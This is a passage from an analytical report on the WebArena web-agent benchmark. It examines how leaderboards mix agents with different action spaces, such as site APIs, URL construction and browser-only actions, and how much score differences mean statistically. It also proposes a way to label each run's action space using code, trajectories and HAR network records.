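*WebOperator* (2025) reports a smaller change, also with the backbone fixed. On a subset of 155 WebArena tasks, giving a GPT-4o agent a "dynamic" action space, one that changes during a task, raised its success rate from 47.74% to 49.03%, a gain of two tasks. Adding a check that each action was valid raised the rate to 53.55%, a gain of a further seven tasks.

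### The missing test of direct URL construction

None of these experiments isolates the effect of direct URL construction. AgentOccam removed `goto` along with other actions, and SteP's patterns came with pages of advice. The comparisons in *WALT* turn all the tools on or off together, so they don't separate tools that change URLs from tools that click. *WALT* reports that URL-based tools have the shortest scripts, which is evidence that they save steps but doesn't show that they raise the success rate.

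A proper test would keep the model, prompt, observations and other actions the same and vary only how the agent may use URLs. One version of the agent could open any URL, while another could open only URLs it had already seen in full. A third, given URL patterns in its prompt, would show how much a developer's knowledge adds to what the model can work out itself.

Counting actions can't replace a controlled comparison. *WebNavigator* (2026) lists 12 actions for the original WebArena agent, 20 for BrowserGym, eight for AgentOccam, 27 for SteP and six for its own agent. SteP's total presumably includes its 14 policies. BrowserGym's count depends on the configuration, since *WebChoreArena* used 15 of its actions.

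WebNavigator's own list is the shortest, with six actions and no `goto`. But the agent also has a "Teleport" stage, which uses a stored map of the site to take it to a page that suits the task. It falls back on ordinary actions when no stored page matches well enough, which happened in at most 9.1% of cases. WebNavigator can therefore have more help with navigation than an agent with 12 actions.

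### How large a difference has to be

Even if two agents are equally good, their scores will differ somewhat by chance. The usual estimate of this uncertainty treats the 812 tasks as a random sample from all the tasks that WebArena's designers could have written. For a success rate p on n independent tasks, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.5 and n = 812, the standard error of a score is about 1.8 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 3.4 points on either side of the score. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 2.5 points if their errors are independent.

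WebArena's 812 tasks aren't independent, because they come from 241 templates. An agent that can sort one category of products by price can probably sort another, and an agent that can't find the sorting menu is likely to fail all of those tasks. Several tasks from one template therefore provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks.

In the extreme case, an agent would always pass or fail all the tasks in a template together. The benchmark would then have only 241 independent results, and the standard error would be √(0.25/241), or about 3.2 points. More generally, for templates of equal size, correlation multiplies the variance by

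1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of tasks per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. WebArena has about 3.4 tasks per template. A correlation of 0.5 would give a standard error of about 2.6 points.

Running both versions of an agent on the same tasks makes the comparison more reliable, because an especially easy or hard set of tasks affects both. How much it helps depends on how many tasks only one version completed, which can't be worked out from average scores. The model's randomness also adds error. Lou and colleagues limited this by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero.

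By this standard, the gains from site APIs are far too large to be due to chance. Most of the changes from SkillWeaver's and WALT's tools could be due to chance, though the gains for GPT-5-nano are more convincing because they also appeared on VisualWebArena. WebOperator's two extra tasks are very weak evidence of improvement, since the standard error on 155 tasks is about 4 points.

The leaderboard scores of SteP (33.5%) and the hybrid agent (35.8%) are too close for their order to mean much, even before considering their action spaces. The smallest gain that Lou and colleagues found from site APIs, 12.4 points, is larger than the 10.1-point gap between first and sixth place in Steel.dev's November 2026 table. The effect may well be smaller at the top of the table, because an agent that already completes 70% of tasks by browsing has less to gain from APIs.

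## How later papers and readers used the mixed scores

Papers from 2025 and 2026 often put agents with different action spaces in one comparison table, but this rarely led to a false claim. When authors wrongly called an agent the best on WebArena, it was usually because they had left out agents with higher scores. The mixing mattered more when one team copied a row from another team's table without the footnote that explained it.

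The evidence is a small sample of nine works, chosen by hand. It favors papers that introduced tools or APIs, reported a high score or came from the developer of a leading model, so its share of mixed tables can't be generalized. Seven of the works are the papers by Song and colleagues, Wang and colleagues and Lou and colleagues, along with *SkillWeaver*, *WebChoreArena*, *WALT* and *WebOperator*. The eighth is OpenAI's *Computer Using Agent*, the January 2025 announcement of the model behind Operator. The ninth is *Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025), which describes an agent from H Company that works from screenshots.

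A statement in a later paper is false if scores published at the time contradict it. A comparison can also be true but uninformative, because the agents differ in too many ways to tell what caused the gap in their scores. In other cases, the paper may be sound, and only someone who reads the table without the text might misunderstand it.

| Work | Different action spaces together? | Marking | "State of the art" claim on WebArena |
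|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Yes: browsing, API-only and hybrid agents | Row names and footnotes | Best "task-agnostic" agent, 38.9%; needs the APIs |
| OpenAI | Yes: general screen control and web-specific agents | Separate columns | Yes, 58.1% |
| *SkillWeaver* | Yes: custom tools and plain browsing | "+ Skills" rows; unexplained asterisk on SteP | None |
| *WebChoreArena* | Yes: one agent has a terminal | Text only | None |
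| *WALT* | Yes: site APIs, custom tools and plain browsing | Text only | Yes, 50.1%; false |
| Andreux and colleagues | Unclear | None for WebArena | Yes, 69.6% |
| *WebOperator* | Different browser actions; no confirmed API user | Separate table of features | Yes, 54.6%; false as worded |
| Wang and colleagues | Different browser actions; no confirmed API user | None | Yes, 71.2% |
| Lou and colleagues | Yes: site APIs, custom tools and plain browsing | Scores with and without tools | None |

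Five of the nine papers list agents that have site APIs, custom tools or a terminal alongside agents that don't. Of the six claims to the best score, only the one by Song and colleagues depends on API access.

### The claim that needed APIs

Song and colleagues compare their three agents with four earlier ones. Their table has no column for the action space, but it is hard to misread. The rows for their own agents are called "Browsing Agent", "API-Based Agent" and "Hybrid Agent", and the difference between these agents is the subject of the paper. In footnotes, they warn that SteP's prompts draw on WebArena's tasks and explain that the API-only and hybrid agents' forum scores rely on APIs that Song and colleagues wrote themselves.

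The hybrid agent's 38.9% is 3.4 points above the next "task-agnostic" agent, Agent Workflow Memory. That lead depends on APIs, since the browsing agent scores 14.8% and beats only the original WebArena baseline. The paper argues that APIs help, so this dependence is not a flaw.

A different weakness of the claim is that Song and colleagues' table omits AgentOccam, which had reported 45.7% with browser actions alone in October 2024. The current version of their paper cites work from 2025, so it could have included that result. They might say that AgentOccam isn't task-agnostic, and *WebChoreArena* does describe it as designed specifically for WebArena. Whether the claim is false therefore depends on the meaning of "task-agnostic", which nobody has defined very precisely.

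### Footnotes that got lost

*SkillWeaver*'s table also includes SteP, marked with an asterisk that the caption doesn't explain. The asterisk may be left over from the footnote in Song and colleagues' table, since Yueqi Song co-wrote both papers. *SkillWeaver* does mention in its text that people wrote SteP's workflows. SteP scores 33.0% in *SkillWeaver*'s table and 36.5% in Song and colleagues' table, apparently because the two teams used different runs.

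SkillWeaver reports that its agent beats SteP on the store admin portal and the map, and presents this as a sign that model-written tools can compete with workflows written by experts. The comparison is true but uninformative, because the leads amount to about three tasks on the admin portal and four on the map, and SteP is ahead overall, at 33.0% to 29.8%.

The team's separate comparison with official site APIs is more useful because the reader knows what each agent could use. In a chart that groups the sites by the quality of their APIs, the model-written tools did about as well as the official APIs on the forum and the shop, but worse on GitLab and the map.

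*WALT* puts three kinds of agent in one table without distinguishing them. It places Song and colleagues' agent under "API-using web agents" in the text but lists it as "Hybrid Agent" in the table, without explaining there what it is a hybrid of. The table also repeats the agent's forum score of 51.9% without the footnote about the added APIs.

This omission is the clearest case in the sample of a missing label hindering a comparison. The hybrid agent had 13 endpoints that its developers had added to the forum site, while WALT had to use the forum as it was. Someone who looks only at the table would see WALT's forum score of 48.5% and conclude that the hybrid agent is slightly better at using a forum.

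Over the whole benchmark, *WALT*'s table shows 50.1% for WALT and 38.9% for the hybrid agent, but WALT used GPT-5 and the hybrid agent used GPT-4o. The newer model, rather than WALT's tools, accounts for nearly all of the gap. When Lou and colleagues ran both agents with GPT-5, WALT scored 50.9% and the hybrid agent scored 49.9%.

Copying can spread errors as well as remove footnotes. *WebOperator* and Wang and colleagues list the same nine earlier agents in the same order with the same scores. Both tables give BrowserGym an overall score of 15.0%, which is impossibly low given its scores on the individual sites. Those scores add up to about 142 completed tasks, or 17.5% of the benchmark, even if the agent failed every task that spans several sites. Either Wang and colleagues reused *WebOperator*'s rows or both teams took them from a common source.

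Unlike *WebOperator*'s table, Wang and colleagues' table has no column for the model behind each agent, so its readers can't see that BrowserGym's score came from GPT-4 and that ColorBrowserAgent, in the last row, used GPT-5. A later paper could omit a column for the action space just as easily.

### False claims to the top score

*WALT* appeared in October 2025 and describes its 50.1% as state of the art. OpenAI had reported 58.1% that January, and Marreed and colleagues had reported 61.7% for IBM's CUGA in March. Neither score is in *WALT*'s WebArena table. The text also says WALT had the best result on five of the six task groups and tied on the sixth. The paper's table shows it was best on four and tied on one. On the sixth, the forum tasks, it scored below every other agent with a listed score.

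In December 2025, *WebOperator* similarly described its score of 54.6% as "outperforming all existing methods on the benchmark". Higher scores had already been published, including Surfer 2's 69.6%. The abstract more carefully ties the claim to GPT-4o.

*WebOperator* does include a second, narrower comparison, limited to tree-search agents running on GPT-4o. These agents explore several possible next steps and can return to an earlier one. *WebOperator* describes the conditions as identical, which is too strong, because the other agents' scores come from their own papers and the search limits use different units. WebOperator had 20 steps for a whole task, while two of its rivals had 10 steps for each subtask. Holding the model fixed is still an improvement. A separate feature table lists WebOperator as the only one of these agents that adapts its action space during a task, but the score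 tables omit this.

Wang and colleagues compare their 71.2% with CUGA's 61.7% and report a relative improvement of 15.38%. Because they leave out Surfer 2, their lead over the best earlier agent appears to be 9.5 points. It was 1.6 points, about one standard error. Their claim to the top score still holds after this correction, unlike the claims made for WALT and WebOperator.

Textbook-style summaries can be further out of date. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (June 2026) puts the best WebArena agents at around 35–45%. That was about right in late 2024, but WebTactix had reached 74.3% four months before the guide appeared.

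A quick check of the leaderboard would have prevented these false statements. None of them came from confusing an API agent with a browsing agent, so an action-space column would not have helped.

The guide says that WebArena agents act through "a browser automation API". This means software for controlling a browser, not a site API, but there is a small risk that readers will confuse the two. *SkillWeaver*'s "APIs" pose the same problem for anyone who classifies agents by searching papers for "API".

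### Baselines picked from the leaderboard

*WebChoreArena*, a paper from the University of Tokyo, used the WebArena team's spreadsheet as it stood in April 2025 to decide which agents to test on its new tasks. It chose AgentOccam, which was then the highest-scoring open-source agent, and an agent based on BrowserGym. Other researchers also often built on these two agents.

The team considered leaderboard rank but also needed agents it could run. It tried OpenAI's Operator but couldn't connect it to the WebArena sites, which lacked a secure connection. The team therefore turned to the best agents on the leaderboard with public code, both of which happened to be browser-only.

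The team had considered replacing BrowserGym's usual actions with Python code. In a preliminary test on 102 tasks, GPT-5 had a success rate of 50.0% with the usual actions and 19.6% with code, so the team kept the usual actions. The gap is far too large to be chance, so a more flexible action space does not always raise scores.

*WebChoreArena* doesn't assume that agents have access to site APIs, and it leaves the relationship between API-based and browser-based benchmarks to later work. A later table nevertheless includes OpenHands-sdk, which has a terminal and a file editor as well as a browser. The text lists these tools, but the table doesn't. OpenHands-sdk came last with 33.1%, so the extra tools didn't put it ahead of the other three agents, which scored between 45.1% and 48.3%.

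The leaderboard was less useful to Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) in *WAREX*. WAREX sits between an agent and a website and simulates common failures, such as slow connections, server errors and scripts that load late. To test it on WebArena, Kara and colleagues chose SteP, which they call "a state-of-the-art agent on the public leaderboard". SteP led the leaderboard in July 2024, but by early 2025 its score of 33.5% was well behind AgentOccam's 45.7% and OpenAI's 58.1%.

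Kara and colleagues found that simulated failures sharply reduced success rates and concluded that state-of-the-art agents have limited robustness. They tested two other agents, but on other benchmarks, so their WebArena evidence comes entirely from SteP. People wrote SteP's instructions for pages that load properly. An agent with more general instructions might cope better with an error page, but testing only SteP on WebArena can't show whether it would.

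*AI Agents That Matter*, from a Princeton group, warned that a company might choose SteP because of its rank and be disappointed. In this case, researchers at Stanford and Microsoft relied on the rank. A label might not have helped, because the spreadsheet already noted SteP's human-written plans beside its score. Kara and colleagues' summary of SteP describes its stack of policies but doesn't mention who wrote them.

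Wang and colleagues list SteP at 3.1% on WebChoreArena, which sets unfamiliar tasks on the same sites as WebArena, compared with 21.2% for BrowserGym. They took both figures from a paper about another agent, WebDART, and describe them as GPT-5 results. SteP's low score fits the Princeton group's prediction that its policies would be of little use outside the tasks they were written for. The figures need caution, though, because *WebChoreArena* reports 48.3% for BrowserGym with GPT-5, more than twice the score Wang and colleagues list.

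### Developers who kept the groups apart

OpenAI's announcement includes a table that lists general-interface and web-specific agents in separate columns. It gives WebArena scores of 36.2% for the best earlier agent that used a "universal interface" of screen, mouse and keyboard, 57.1% for the best earlier web browsing agent, and 58.1% for OpenAI's model.

Readers need both columns to see that OpenAI's model scored 21.9 points higher than other general agents and about the same as the best specialist. Its lead over the specialist was one point, or eight tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

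The division groups agents by how general their interface is, not strictly by action space. The web-specific group could include agents that call site APIs as well as agents that only click.

OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) is more specific about OpenAI's own agent. For WebArena, OpenAI ran the model in Operator's browser because the model navigates visually, with controls such as the search bar and the back button. It had no tool calls for controlling navigation, though it could presumably still type an address into the bar. This is enough to classify OpenAI's leaderboard entry as browser-only, even though the public result tables don't disclose its actions. Moonshot AI made a comparable disclosure for Kimi K2.5.

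Andreux and colleagues explain why such a division matters on another benchmark, OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop software. OSWorld has one category for agents that use only the graphical interface and a broader one that also allows code and API calls. Andreux and colleagues entered Surfer 2 in the stricter category because they argue that code and APIs can inflate scores through shortcuts. They claim the best result in that category, 60.1%, and acknowledge that an agent in the broader category had reached 69.9%.

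The same authors make no such division for WebArena, although Surfer 2 uses mouse and keyboard there too. This is probably because OSWorld already had the categories and WebArena didn't. Without categories, authors can still describe an agent's action space in a footnote.

OSWorld's stricter category isn't watertight either. In one task, Surfer 2 had to change Chrome's language to Korean, and it did so by opening a terminal and typing system commands, all through the graphical interface. (The benchmark classes the task as impossible, so it didn't count toward the score.)

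### Different tasks, judges and tips

Even agents with identical action spaces may have been tested on different versions of WebArena's tasks. Andreux and colleagues reviewed the tasks by hand and corrected 71 of them. Some corrections only fixed spelling, such as changing "canlled" to "cancelled". Others changed the expected answer, for example from 24 orders to 21.

They also replaced WebArena's string matching with a majority vote among five GPT-4.1 judges. This could raise the score, because the judges can accept harmless differences in wording, or lower it, because they can reject a wrong answer that contains the required words.

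Surfer 2 scored 69.6% with the corrected tasks and 67.4% without them, a difference of about 18 tasks. That is enough to change its ranking against Claude Code with GBOX MCP, which ran in the same month and scored 68.0%. Both Surfer 2 scores come from language-model judges, so it has no published score under the original string matching. Steel.dev's top ten for November 2026 doesn't include Surfer 2, though 69.6% would put it fourth. This may be because Steel.dev restricts results from modified graders.

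Andreux and colleagues had good reasons for making corrections. *WebChoreArena* reports faulty annotations or evaluation problems in 134 of the 229 tasks that the same agent had failed with each of three different models. That is about 20% of the 684 tasks it considered, which exclude the map tasks. It estimates that scores on the original benchmark will level off at around 80%. An agent tested on repaired tasks has a higher maximum score, and this advantage grows as agents approach that maximum.

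The map is the only site where ColorBrowserAgent did worse than CUGA (55.9% against 64.2%), and a faulty search function could be part of the reason. According to *WebChoreArena*, some locations have been missing from the map's search results since April 2025. CUGA's WebArena result dates from February 2025, before the problem began. Kara and colleagues left the map out because they had trouble setting it up, and Andreux and colleagues had to repair it by hand.

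The advice in prompts also varies. OpenAI gave its agent tips for each WebArena site. Andreux and colleagues wrote short prompts for each category of site, loosely inspired by OpenAI's, and found that small wording changes could move accuracy by 5–10%. The *WebChoreArena* team gave OpenAI's tips to the agents it tested.

At least three of the tips that Wang and colleagues print for ColorBrowserAgent match, word for word, the OpenAI tips that *WebChoreArena* reproduces. One is the odd rule about orders marked "processing". Wang and colleagues describe their tips as lessons that people drew from the agent's failures, but that can't fully explain these three.

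Shared tips may also explain part of the disagreement over BrowserGym. Wang and colleagues' table of WebChoreArena results lists ColorBrowserAgent at 47.4% and BrowserGym at 21.2%. When the *WebChoreArena* team ran both agents, ColorBrowserAgent scored 47.9% and BrowserGym 48.3%.

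## What labeling the old entries would require

To label the old entries, someone would have to find out which actions each agent could take and which it took, and publish both next to the score. For many entries this mostly means reading papers and code. For others the evidence has disappeared or was never public, so "undisclosed" has to be one of the labels. Even with a label, a hybrid agent would need a new run to get a browsing score.

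A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. Save a dated copy of the result table and label that copy, since the live tables change.
2. Define the labels, including a rule for URL construction, before looking at any entry.
3. Collect the paper, code, settings and trajectories for the run behind each score.
4. Classify the actions, and have a second person review the unclear cases.
5. Send each developer the draft label and the evidence for it, and allow about a month for a reply.
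6. Publish the label with its evidence, the date of the check and a confidence level.

### Which table and which run

Steel.dev's November 2026 table is the better starting point. It has 52 rows, against 41 in the WebArena team's spreadsheet from a year earlier, and it already includes the origin of most scores. The spreadsheet is still necessary for its original notes and trajectory links.

Each label should apply to one run rather than to an agent's name. IBM has used the name CUGA for systems with different action spaces, and Song and colleagues' hybrid agent has two scores. Each label therefore needs to include the run's date, backbone model, scaffold version and number of tasks.

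The number of tasks can vary for mundane reasons. *Web$hell* (2026), a paper on a new interface for web agents, reports results on 789 of the 812 tasks in ServiceNow's revised benchmark, because its developers couldn't download the Wikipedia data that the other 23 need. Subsets can also change size between versions. The workshop abstract for *WebArena Verified* describes a "Hard" subset of 137 tasks, but the "Hard" subset in the released package has 258.

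### What to record

A single label such as "hybrid" leaves out too much. Five fields would cover the differences that matter most:

| Field | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Actions offered | Browser operations, site APIs, custom tools, a shell or other code, with the full list where available |
| Actions used | Share of tasks with each kind of action |
| Author of the APIs or tools | The site's developers, the agent's developers or a language model |
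| Built-in site knowledge | None, API documentation, written advice, URL patterns, stored site maps or answers to particular tasks |
| URL construction | Whether the agent could open any address, and how many constructed addresses it opened |

Any of these can also be "undisclosed".

Each entry needs separate fields for the actions offered and the actions used, because models choose differently from the same list. Chow and colleagues gave several models both browser and API actions in their security tests. Claude called APIs more often, while Gemini and DeepSeek relied more on the browser. A label based only on the trajectories would make these agents appear to have different action spaces.

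The authorship field would show that Song and colleagues wrote 13 of the forum's 31 endpoints. It would also distinguish SkillWeaver's model-written functions from GitLab's official API, although both are called "API" in the papers.

Site knowledge needs its own field because it can help an agent whose actions stay the same. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on a 165-task subset of WebArena. One comparison added "Guide Text", which describes useful routes and fields but not the answer. For a question about best-selling products, for example, it directs the agent to the Bestsellers report and gives the dates to enter. With a 25-step limit, the agent completed 63 tasks with the guide and 57 without it. That difference could be chance (p = 0.39), but a reader comparing two agents would still want to know which one had the guide.

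The labels would have to distinguish "undisclosed" from "none". *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu, et al., 2026) describes a shared format for AI evaluation results that handles this well by recording an unknown setting, such as temperature, as unknown instead of filling in a default. Labeling an old WebArena entry "browser-only" by default would often be right, but it would hide the missing disclosures that the labels are supposed to reveal.

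Four entries show how the fields would work in practice:

| Entry | Actions offered | Actions used | Author of APIs or tools | Site knowledge | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-API Hybrid Agent | Browser, Python, site APIs | Both kinds on 77.7% of tasks | Site developers, plus 13 forum endpoints by the agent's developers | API documentation | High |
| SteP | Browser, notes, calls to other prompts | Not yet counted | No APIs or custom tools | Written advice, URL patterns, one built-in answer | High |
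| IBM CUGA | Probably browser-only | Not yet counted | No tools described for this run | Site map that the agent builds | Medium |
| DeepSky | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None |

High confidence would mean that the run's prompts, code or settings list the actions. Medium confidence would mean that a reviewer inferred the actions from a good description, and low confidence would mean that the only evidence is second-hand.

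### A test for constructed URLs

A program could apply the earlier test for URL construction. It would check every address the agent opens with `goto` or types into an address bar, and count the address as constructed if no earlier observation from the same task contained it in full.

Observations include page content, the address bar, the task wording and the starting addresses. They exclude the standing instructions in the prompt, because otherwise a developer could list useful addresses there and none would count as constructed. The program also has to treat different forms of the same address as equal, such as a relative link and its full URL.

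The rule will mislead in some cases, such as the hybrid agent's attempt at the task about deleting negative reviews for a pair of running shorts. In Song and colleagues' trace, the agent requests the list of products from the API, takes the product's address from the reply and opens it in the browser. The agent passes the test because the address had already appeared in the API reply, although no page had led it there. Recording where each address first appeared and counting API replies separately from pages would fix this.

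SteP could pass the test for a different reason. Forum pages usually link each member's name to the same address that SteP's `find_user` pattern produces. If that link was already on the screen, opening the address counts as ordinary browsing, even though the agent was following a built-in pattern. Because the test measures only what the agent did, it can miss knowledge the developers supplied, which the site-knowledge field has to show.

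Agents that see only screenshots have the opposite problem, because they can fail the test by opening an address that was the hidden target of a link. Shortening an address to return to a site's homepage would also count as construction, though few people would call it a shortcut. It would therefore make sense to publish some of the constructed addresses along with the count.

The test also requires roughly the records that Gan and colleagues kept: the current URL, a simplified copy of the page, the action, its status, and screenshots from before and after each step. If a trajectory contains only action descriptions, or shows a custom tool's name without the addresses it opened, the right label is "undisclosed".

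### What survives from the old runs

The team's trajectory rule dates from September 2024, and 26 of the spreadsheet's 41 rows are older. Some of those entries have trajectories anyway, but others, such as WebPilot, have none.

Code is available more often. Steel.dev lists the scaffold code as open for 33 of the 52 rows, closed for three and uncertain for 16. Labeling would be harder than these counts suggest, since many of the 33 rows are for bare models that ran in somebody else's scaffold. The uncertain rows include the hybrid agent, because Steel.dev couldn't confirm that Song and colleagues had released their exact extension of OpenHands.

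A public repository doesn't always show what happened in a particular run. Steel.dev found conflicting default models for one component in Agent Workflow Memory's code. WebUncertainty's repository has a README and a list of dependencies but no runnable agent. The link to AgentSymbiotic's anonymized code returned an error when Steel.dev tried it. A reviewer should save copies of the evidence, since more links will break.

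When sources disagree, the reviewer needs to rank them. Gan and colleagues put the state of the site first, then screenshots, execution results and the final answer. They never let the agent's memory or analysis override what happened on the site. To label an action space, the reviewer should look first to the run's settings and code for the actions offered, and to the trajectories for the actions the agent used. A later paper or a developer's recollection is weaker evidence for both.

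Trajectories are better evidence that an action was available to an agent than that it wasn't, since an agent may have a shell and never use it.

Reading everything would be impractical, since complete records for 52 entries would amount to about 42,000 trajectories. A text search for terms such as `requests.get`, `curl` and `/api/` would find the obvious cases, and a reviewer could then read a random sample for the rest. If an agent made API calls on a fraction q of its tasks, the chance that n randomly chosen trajectories contain none is about

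(1 − q)ⁿ.

If an agent used APIs on 5% of tasks (q = 0.05), a sample of 60 trajectories (n = 60) would have just under a 5% chance of including none of those tasks. Checking 60 trajectories per entry would usually catch such an agent but miss one that used APIs on only a handful of tasks.

It is harder to tell whether an agent succeeded than which actions it took, because the released trajectory files have no clear pass or fail field. A reviewer can count how often an agent called an API, but not how often those runs succeeded. Rerunning the original evaluator would work for some answers, but checks on a site's state require the site as the agent left it.

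Even a clear pass or fail may be wrong. When Gan and colleagues reviewed failed runs by hand, they found nine to 14 more successes per setting among the 165 tasks. They published both the original and corrected scores. A labeling project should likewise keep the original score unchanged, so nobody mistakes a change in grading for a change in the label.

### How WebArena-Verified keeps records

ServiceNow's revised benchmark solves part of this problem for new runs. According to ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the agent's developer saves the agent's response to each task in a fixed format, along with a HAR file of the browser's network traffic. Anyone can score those files later without running the websites. The result includes checksums for the evaluator's code and the tasks, so readers can tell whether two scores came from the same version.

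The agent's response has to state what kind of task it performed (retrieving information, changing something or navigating), whether it succeeded and what data it found. The evaluator converts equivalent values to a common form before comparing them. In ServiceNow's example, which asks for the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023, "Jan" and "January" both count as correct, and no language model judges the answer.

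For the network check, the software turns the HAR file into a list of events, each with a request's address, method, status and referring page. It uses the request's headers to identify page loads, and the method to separate navigation from changes such as submitting a form. Each check then looks for an expected event. According to ServiceNow, a check can require the event to be the last one or accept a match anywhere in the run, and it can ignore parts of the address that change between runs.

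ServiceNow can't use *WebArena Verified* to score most old entries. The newest rows in the November 2025 spreadsheet are from October 2025, before its scheduled public release that December. Old trajectories may contain the same actions in another format, but without a HAR file there is no network traffic to score.

The WebArena-Verified form for new submissions doesn't solve the labeling problem, because it has no field for the action space. It requires a name, a model, a link to a paper or model page, and a contact address. A link to the code is optional, and the software fills in the leaderboard and the number of completed tasks. Adding a field for the action space would be easy, because the software already checks each submission package automatically. A labeler could send questions to the contact address.

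An action-space field is of little use if people leave it blank. In the AI Alliance's benchmark registry, the `action_space` field for *WebArena Verified* contains an empty list. That field describes the benchmark rather than a particular agent, but the same could easily happen on a submission form that accepts empty values.

### API calls that a HAR file misses

A HAR file is a record of one browser's traffic, not of everything the agent did. Whether it includes an API call depends on which program sent the request:

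| Source of the API call | In the browser's HAR file? | What a reviewer would see |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens an API address with `goto` | Yes | A page load with an API address |
| The site's own page requests data in the background | Yes | An API request that the agent didn't choose to make |
| The agent runs JavaScript on the page | Yes | Something very similar to the site's own background request |
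| A Python process using the `requests` library, or `curl` in a shell | No | Nothing |
| A custom tool with its own hidden browser | No | Nothing, unless someone records that browser too |
| Playwright's separate feature for sending requests | Depends on the recording setup | Needs a test with the version in question |

Counting API addresses in a HAR file could overstate or understate an agent's API use. GitLab's own pages call its API when a person clicks through them, so a browser-only agent would appear to use it. The hybrid agent sends its calls through Python's `requests` library, outside the browser, so nearly all of them would be missing from the file.

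If the HAR file lists an API address as a page load, the agent probably opened it deliberately, since a site's background requests don't replace the page. JavaScript that the agent ran is harder to tell apart from the site's own scripts, so a reviewer would also need the list of actions.

An API agent could also pass some tasks with an almost empty HAR file. The evaluation result for ServiceNow's question about monthly orders contains only a response check, so an agent could get the right numbers from a Python script without opening the store's admin portal. A correct answer with no visit to a relevant page strongly suggests that the agent got the answer some other way, but it doesn't show how.

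For new runs, WebArena's hosts could do better by comparing the HAR file with the web server's log, because they control the websites. A web server can log every request it receives, whichever program sent it, so the comparison would show which requests bypassed the browser. Requests sent with Python's `requests` library also include the library's name unless the developer changes the setting. This method would work for old entries only if somebody kept the server logs.

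File size shouldn't stop developers from publishing these records. ServiceNow's *Utilities* describes a command that removes images, fonts, style sheets and scripts from a HAR file but keeps pages, API requests and form submissions. The command shrinks one example from 786 to 184 kilobytes. If every file were that size, the files for all 812 tasks would take up about 150 megabytes.

### Why filtering can't produce a browsing score

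It might seem that a reviewer could get a browser-only score for a hybrid agent by keeping the tasks on which it only browsed. The hybrid agent shows why this doesn't work. Song and colleagues report how often it used each kind of action and how often it then succeeded:

| Actions used | Share of tasks | Success rate | Successes as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing only | 14.3% | 25% | 3.6% |
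| API only | 8.0% | 40% | 3.2% |
| Both | 77.7% | 42% | 32.6% |

(The last column adds up to 39.4%, not the reported 38.9%, probably because Song and colleagues rounded the success rates.)

The hybrid agent browsed without using an API on about 116 tasks and completed about 29 of them, or 3.6% of the benchmark. Song and colleagues' browsing agent, which also ran on GPT-4o, completed about 120 tasks, or 14.8%. Counting every task with an API call as a failure is clearly too harsh, because the hybrid agent could presumably have completed some of those tasks by browsing instead.

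Using the 25% success rate instead doesn't help, because it covers only the tasks on which the agent chose to browse, and the agent's prompt told it to try the APIs first. Those tasks aren't a random sample, so the agent's success rate on them may be higher or lower than it would be if the agent browsed on the others.

The old run puts only very wide limits on the agent's browsing score. Without an API, the score would be 3.6% if the agent failed all the other tasks and 89.3% if it completed them all, because those tasks make up 85.7% of the benchmark. Nothing in the trajectories narrows this range much.

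The browsing agent's 14.8% can't serve as the missing score either, because that agent had a different scaffold. Lou and colleagues' later experiment is closer to what is needed, because they removed the APIs and kept the scaffold. Filtering is safe only for an agent that never called an API on any task, and for that agent it is unnecessary.

### What a rerun would cost

For a rerun, the developer would remove the API actions and the instructions for using them, and keep the model, scaffold and rest of the prompt the same. The evaluator should also grade both versions the same way. In Chow and colleagues' tests, the reactive agents could pass under either a common set of checks or WebArena-Verified's own evaluator, while their API-based agent, Baya, could pass only under the common checks. This was a sensible way to credit browser agents for valid work, but it gave them an extra chance to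 pass.

Chow and colleagues also ran nearly the right comparison on 581 single-site tasks, between a reactive agent that could only browse and one that also had APIs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the success rate rose from 52.3% to 59.0% when the agent had APIs. Their per-site results imply increases from 50.9% to 70.7% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 62.0% to 70.4% with GPT-5.6 Luna. The agent with APIs also received advice about the sites, so the APIs may not account for all of the gain. Even so, two of the three gains are smaller than any that Lou and colleagues measured, which is another reason not to estimate a browsing score by subtracting a standard amount.

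The model fees would be modest. Chow and colleagues' browsing agent cost about $0.16 per task and took a minute, while the version with APIs cost $0.34 and took almost a minute and a half. At those rates, running both versions on 812 tasks would cost about $410. The two runs would take about 33 hours one after the other, though Chow and colleagues ran up to five tasks at once on separate copies of the sites. An agent that searches through many possible steps could cost far more. The time a researcher spends restoring an old scaffold probably matters more than the fees.

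Running only the 258-task Hard subset would cut the fees by about two thirds if its tasks cost the same as the others. It would also raise the standard error at a 50% success rate from about 1.8 to 3.1 points. Nobody could compare the result directly with an old score on the full benchmark.

Some entries can't be rerun exactly. Outsiders can't remove actions from proprietary systems such as Narada or Jace.AI. The "GPT-4 + Auto Eval" entry needed a vision model that OpenAI retired in December 2024. Running its scaffold with a newer model would create a new entry, not correct the old one.

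### Steel.dev has already done something similar

In October 2026, Steel.dev added the size and openness of the models to all 52 rows of its WebArena table. It faced much the same difficulties as someone labeling action spaces would, including old papers, vague model names and companies that disclose very little. Each model has an explanation, the date it was checked and a confidence level, and readers can suggest corrections through a link.

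The work revealed that the entry "BrowserGym + GPT-4" had used GPT-4o, so Steel.dev changed the name and kept the score. It also kept a score of 42.1% for the model A3, even though the model's own page lists 41.5%, and explained the difference in a note. Labeling action spaces could turn up similar errors.

A labeled table has to include uncertain classifications. Six of the top ten entries have at least one component that Steel.dev could classify only with low confidence. Steel.dev labels the openness of many models "uncertain" and their sizes "estimated", but still publishes the rows.

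Steel.dev's method for estimating model size shouldn't carry over completely to action spaces. When a company doesn't disclose a model's size, Steel.dev can use the price as a rough guide, and it assumes DeepSky's unknown model is large partly because the agent performs well. Action spaces have no comparable guide. A high score could come from a strong browsing agent or from API calls, so DeepSky's action space should stay "undisclosed" until someone provides evidence.

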